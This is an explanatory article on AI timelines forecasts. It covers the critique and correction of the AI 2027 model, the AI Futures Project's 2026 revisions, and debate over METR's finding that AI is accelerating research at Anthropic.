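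AI 2027 treated algorithms as half of AI progress and computing power as the other half. With central values, the 73 months of the exponential curve shrink to about 38 with the faulty formula and about 48 with the intended one. In the full simulation, fixing the bug moved the time-horizon median about 9 months later.

The fix also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past data much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest models worse. The authors attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing. That is a fair reason not to treat the fit as evidence for the curve.

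Titotal made most of these checks with the central value of each input instead of the sampled output, and said this was an approximation. The AI Futures Project found that the two approaches gave similar arrival dates for the time-horizon method. The approximation is less reliable for benchmarks-and-gaps, because that method adds up skewed delays. Central values also cannot show that the published intervals were too narrow. Titotal assumed that most of the past data would fall inside the curves' 80% interval.

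### Fits that did not enter the forecast

Part of the dispute was about how much of the model came from data. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which reached a score of 1.5 in 2026. Titotal found that the code never used this fit and instead sampled the date of reaching that score from intervals the forecasters had chosen. Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Titotal first wrote that the write-up omitted these intervals, then corrected himself because they were in a table.

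The authors defended using judgment to adjust a fit they had reason to distrust, and edited the text to say that the fit had only informed their intervals. They also largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point. They had built it before METR published its time-horizon data, and they dropped it from their next model.

A graph that the team publicised had a similar problem. It showed a rising curve through METR's data. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced the curve. The team later discovered that a second bug had distorted the curve's shape, and apologised. They argued that the error had understated their case, because the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical draw from the model, which made new AI systems look less impressive than they would have against the true curve. Even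 if that is true, anyone who judged the model by how well new results matched the graph was using the wrong curve.

More broadly, titotal argued that the data could not show which curve was right. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. One was the superexponential curve, and the other accelerates more gently and never reaches infinity. Both fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible.

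He then drew six curves, each with a story for why it might be right, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speedup | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle speedup, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
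| METR's long-term exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

The authors liked this exercise and said it would have fit on their own blog. But it exposes a gap in their mixture. None of the three curves they sampled levels off, so only the all-things-considered forecast could include the possibility that progress stalls permanently.

### How the revisions moved the medians

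Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The revision moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029, and his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The table shows how many months each change added, within sampling error.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
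| Diminishing returns to software research, treated as in Davidson's model | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of current progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
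| Uncertainty about the 10% rate | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

The largest change was to how the model converts research effort into progress, which titotal had barely discussed. He did object to the change in the second row, where only a quarter of the revised model's draws start out superexponential and most of the others switch at a randomly drawn horizon. Titotal said that if growth was still exponential today, the recent speedup in METR's data could no longer justify the superexponential curve. Lifland answered that the argument from planning skills is strongest at long horizons, so it made sense for superexponential growth to start later.

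With the interpolation bug also fixed, the time-horizon median was November 2029, 27 months later than the original. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Titotal thought that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual support or a good match with existing data. He offered no rival forecast and advised plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that nobody can avoid making assumptions about AI timelines, even if they never put a number on them. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about when AI will transform the job market. The two called their model the "least bad" available and said that publishing it let others see their reasoning and correct it, as titotal had.

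*The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's technical points but argues that doing nothing is also a bet. In AI policy, for example, the best career path if transformative AI is expected within a few years differs from the best one if it is expected in 30, and a compromise may serve neither case well. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought that titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics. He added that a model must be good enough to be useful, not just the least bad, and he judged that this one was.

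In the comments on titotal's post, a reader called JWS argued that a poor model is not always better than no model. He cited an economics paper on government debt that helped to justify austerity in Europe and became much less convincing after a spreadsheet error was corrected. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested using many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight.

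JWS's worry is partly justified, because the model influenced its own author. Lifland told AXRP that his median for broadly superhuman AI had been in the mid-2030s a year before publication, and that working on the simple version of the forecast helped bring it forward to about 2031. How much the errors matter depends on the decision. The corrected median of November 2029 is well inside the original 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039. Either a 55% or a 30% chance of an SC before 2028 would be a good reason to prepare for one, but someone who had planned around 2027 as the expected year would have been relying on a date that moved by more than two years once outsiders had checked the model.

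## How the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed with new measurements

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two AI 2027 methods with a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. Its coding milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder. The group revised its forecast three times in 2026, the last time after a measurement that was very unlikely under its model.

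### Three stages

The first stage, automating coding, starts from METR's time-horizon trend. The forecaster states how long a horizon an automated coder (AC) would need and how fast horizons are doubling, and the program converts this into the effective compute required. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that level. Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, while AI's contribution to research speeds up progress.

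The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI reaches the SAR level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. An AC can write the code for an experiment quickly, but someone still needs the skill to choose experiments worth running and work out what the results mean, which is called research taste. The stage is short if AI already has good research taste when the AC arrives and that taste improves quickly. It is longer if the company lacks computing power for experiments.

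In the third stage, AI does all the research. Each advance makes the next idea harder to find, but it also improves the AI's taste, so each experiment yields more. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. Otherwise the acceleration fades, and further progress requires more computing power. With Lifland's inputs, AI went from AC to superintelligence within a year in 26% of the December draws, and within three years in 43%.

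Each draw has its own values for the required horizon, the doubling time, the rate at which AI's taste improves and other inputs. Each forecaster chooses their own distributions for these inputs, so the same equations give them different forecasts. By August 2026, Lifland's median for the rate at which taste improves was 2.3, his colleague Brendan Halstead's was 2.69 and Kokotajlo's was 3, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's dates were the earliest.

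The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model. Faster coding helps less than it did in the old model because researchers still need computing power to run experiments and judgment about which ones to run.

### The revisions of April and August

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, though the earlier of these forecasts was already slightly sooner than the date he had given in December. METR's updated task suite showed faster growth, and three newly tested models continued that trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

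Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so the shorter doubling time probably moved his median more.

The newest measurements were very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that long. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at Kokotajlo's rate. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, still concluded that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low.

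The group also wanted to rely less on time horizons, since it was still unclear what horizon an AC would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. Their favourite was coding speedup, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. A simple version assumes that the gain above 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

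months to AC = doubling time × log₂((speedup at AC − 1) ÷ (speedup now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current speedup of 2, a speedup of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the speedup minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive around May 2028.

However, the present speedup is hard to measure. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which may well be an overestimate. The wait is 33 months if the present speedup is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

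The other new method used revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters accounted for these factors only by adjusting their inputs.

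The program ran the model with each method and mixed the results using weights each forecaster chose, with coding speedup given the most weight. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and Lifland had looked at the simple speedup model's results before setting his speedup inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

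Before the August update, some of the forecasters allowed for possible government action to slow AI down, and others didn't. Starting with that update, all the forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo also adjusted his forecast using the AI 2027 scenario's record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's dated predictions with events and found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Their preferred ways of averaging gave 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately, instead of grouping predictions by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

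By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. It isn't fully comparable with the earlier figure, because the AI Futures Project had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

AI's speedup of software research was much further behind schedule than the other measures in these averages, partly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how large the speedup was when the scenario began. The scenario's takeoff depends on that speedup, so good scores on the other measures are weak evidence that the takeoff is on schedule. The scenario also had China bringing its AI projects together by mid-2026, and there was no sign that this had happened.

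### Adjusting the draws by hand

The forecasters treated the sampled output as a starting point. For example, the model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident because the equations might omit something important, so in August he reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

He then adjusted the time from AC to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and manufacturing, and that effect should make very long takeoffs less likely. He therefore capped the takeoff in each draw at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. An eight-year takeoff, for example, had a 25% chance of being cut to five years and a 25% chance of being cut to two. He also suspected that real research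 has delays the model doesn't include, so with 25% probability he raised any takeoff shorter than six months to six months.

To combine the two adjustments, Halstead reweighted the draws to match his new AC dates. If he used only the 2030 figures, a draw with an AC before that date would count as 0.86 of a draw (60 ÷ 70), and one with a later AC would count as 1.33 (40 ÷ 30). The dates of the later milestones shift with the AC date. Other forecasters can see what he changed and why, even if they disagree with his numbers.

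### The November test

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an 11-week investigation inside the company. Its main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, based on a figure of 1.9 from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

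In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump, with the usual pace before and after it. That reading doesn't hold once the unreleased internal models are included.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's figures that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's sampled distribution, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach 1.7 until five months later, so by this measure progress had gone from well behind the scenario to ahead of it.

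A speedup of 1.7 requires a far larger speedup of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considered a case where AI doubles overall progress. If software and training compute each account for half of progress and only software accelerates, software has to improve three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold speedup requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she put the range at four to nine times, then raised it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12.

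### Keeping only the draws that match

The team kept the August model and its input distributions but discarded every draw that didn't match the inferred speedup. The median SAR date among the remaining draws was February 2027. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on SAR before 2029.

This is a form of Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. The full set of draws represents what the forecaster believed beforehand, and the matching draws represent what the forecaster should believe afterwards, if the model is right:

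P(date, given a match) = P(date and match) ÷ P(match)

Filtering changes the inputs as well as the predicted dates. In the median draw that passed the filter, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. In draws that matched only the November figure, the speedup usually grew faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

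A strict filter treats the measurement as exact. A fuller Bayesian calculation would keep every draw and weight it by how probable METR's findings would be if that draw were true. The two methods can give very different results when the measured value is rare in the model. In an invented example, 4% of draws have a speedup near 1.7, 30% have one near 1.3, and METR's findings are three times as likely if the speedup is near 1.7. The draws near 1.3 would still outweigh those near 1.7 by 30 to 12. METR itself would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3.

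Another problem is that fewer than 400 of 10,000 draws with Kokotajlo's inputs would have a speedup of 1.7 or more. With only 400 draws, the standard error on a probability near one half is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the full set. Running more simulations would reduce that error, but the remaining draws would still come from the tail, where several inputs have unusually fast values at once. A forecaster who states an 80% interval has thought about its two ends, but usually much less about the choice of curve and correlations, which determine how often values fall far beyond those ends and how often they do so together.

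Filtering also assumes that the equations are right. If the model omits a real cause of faster progress, the filter will keep draws whose inputs happen to compensate, and their later dates may be badly wrong. An observation with a prior probability below 4% is a good reason to suspect such an omission.

The forecasters considered possible errors in the inputs and the equations, including how they had modelled AI coding near the AC level. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Halstead had mentioned two other possibilities in August: the model's investment data dated from the previous December, and companies might have unused gains from pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) that would push progress above trend in 2026.

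The team compared the filtered result with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| August model, filtered on a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in coding and research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
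| Labour speedup reported by staff, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

Most of these dates are later than the filtered one, though several of the methods leave out further acceleration from automation. The methods also rely heavily on data from one company, so their results are not independent confirmation. All the authors now expected SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thought they were moving in the right direction but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

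### Objections to the new dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that AI might have caused much less of the acceleration. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. By one model, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would speed up overall progress 1.24 times with no further help from AI. If that happened at Anthropic, everything else would account for a speedup of about 1.5 times, rather than the measured 1.9. A filter set to 1.5 or lower would keep more draws, probably with later dates.

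He also doubted the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported. A sevenfold speedup would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a labour speedup of about 1.3, which would raise overall progress by only 10% to 12%. This probably understates AI's effect, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing frontier models with the older GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expected the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

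His objection to the TED-AI forecast is harder to answer. METR studied AI research, where companies have plenty of data and can check many results automatically. Work in other fields may require data that is slow to collect, and METR's findings are not evidence about how fast AI will improve there. The model treats TED-AI as a further milestone on the same path, using a conversion from research ability to general ability that the forecasters had described as very rough. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for SAR in 2027 and still expect TED-AI much later.

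Outsiders can't settle how much of the speedup came from AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the judgment behind the filter's 1.7 largely on trust.

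*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI. The horizon observed at OpenAI had also grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied.

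Part of this gap may come from Naam's conversion of ECI scores into the 26.7-hour estimate. Even if the true value were a fifth of that, it would still be more than 20 times OpenAI's figure.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, as in the original plot, where the length of task models could complete doubled every four months. METR also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the new results don't simply extend the older measurements.

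A constant gap between AI performance on tests and on real work would delay the forecast milestones, but slower growth on real work would undermine the trend. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only four months, and he had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. Even so, his figures are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI.

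The evidence on research taste is also mixed. The AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. One of METR's new open-ended tasks was to design AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. METR tested public models, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but the result fits poorly with the filtered draws, in which AI's taste typically equalled a median researcher's by September.
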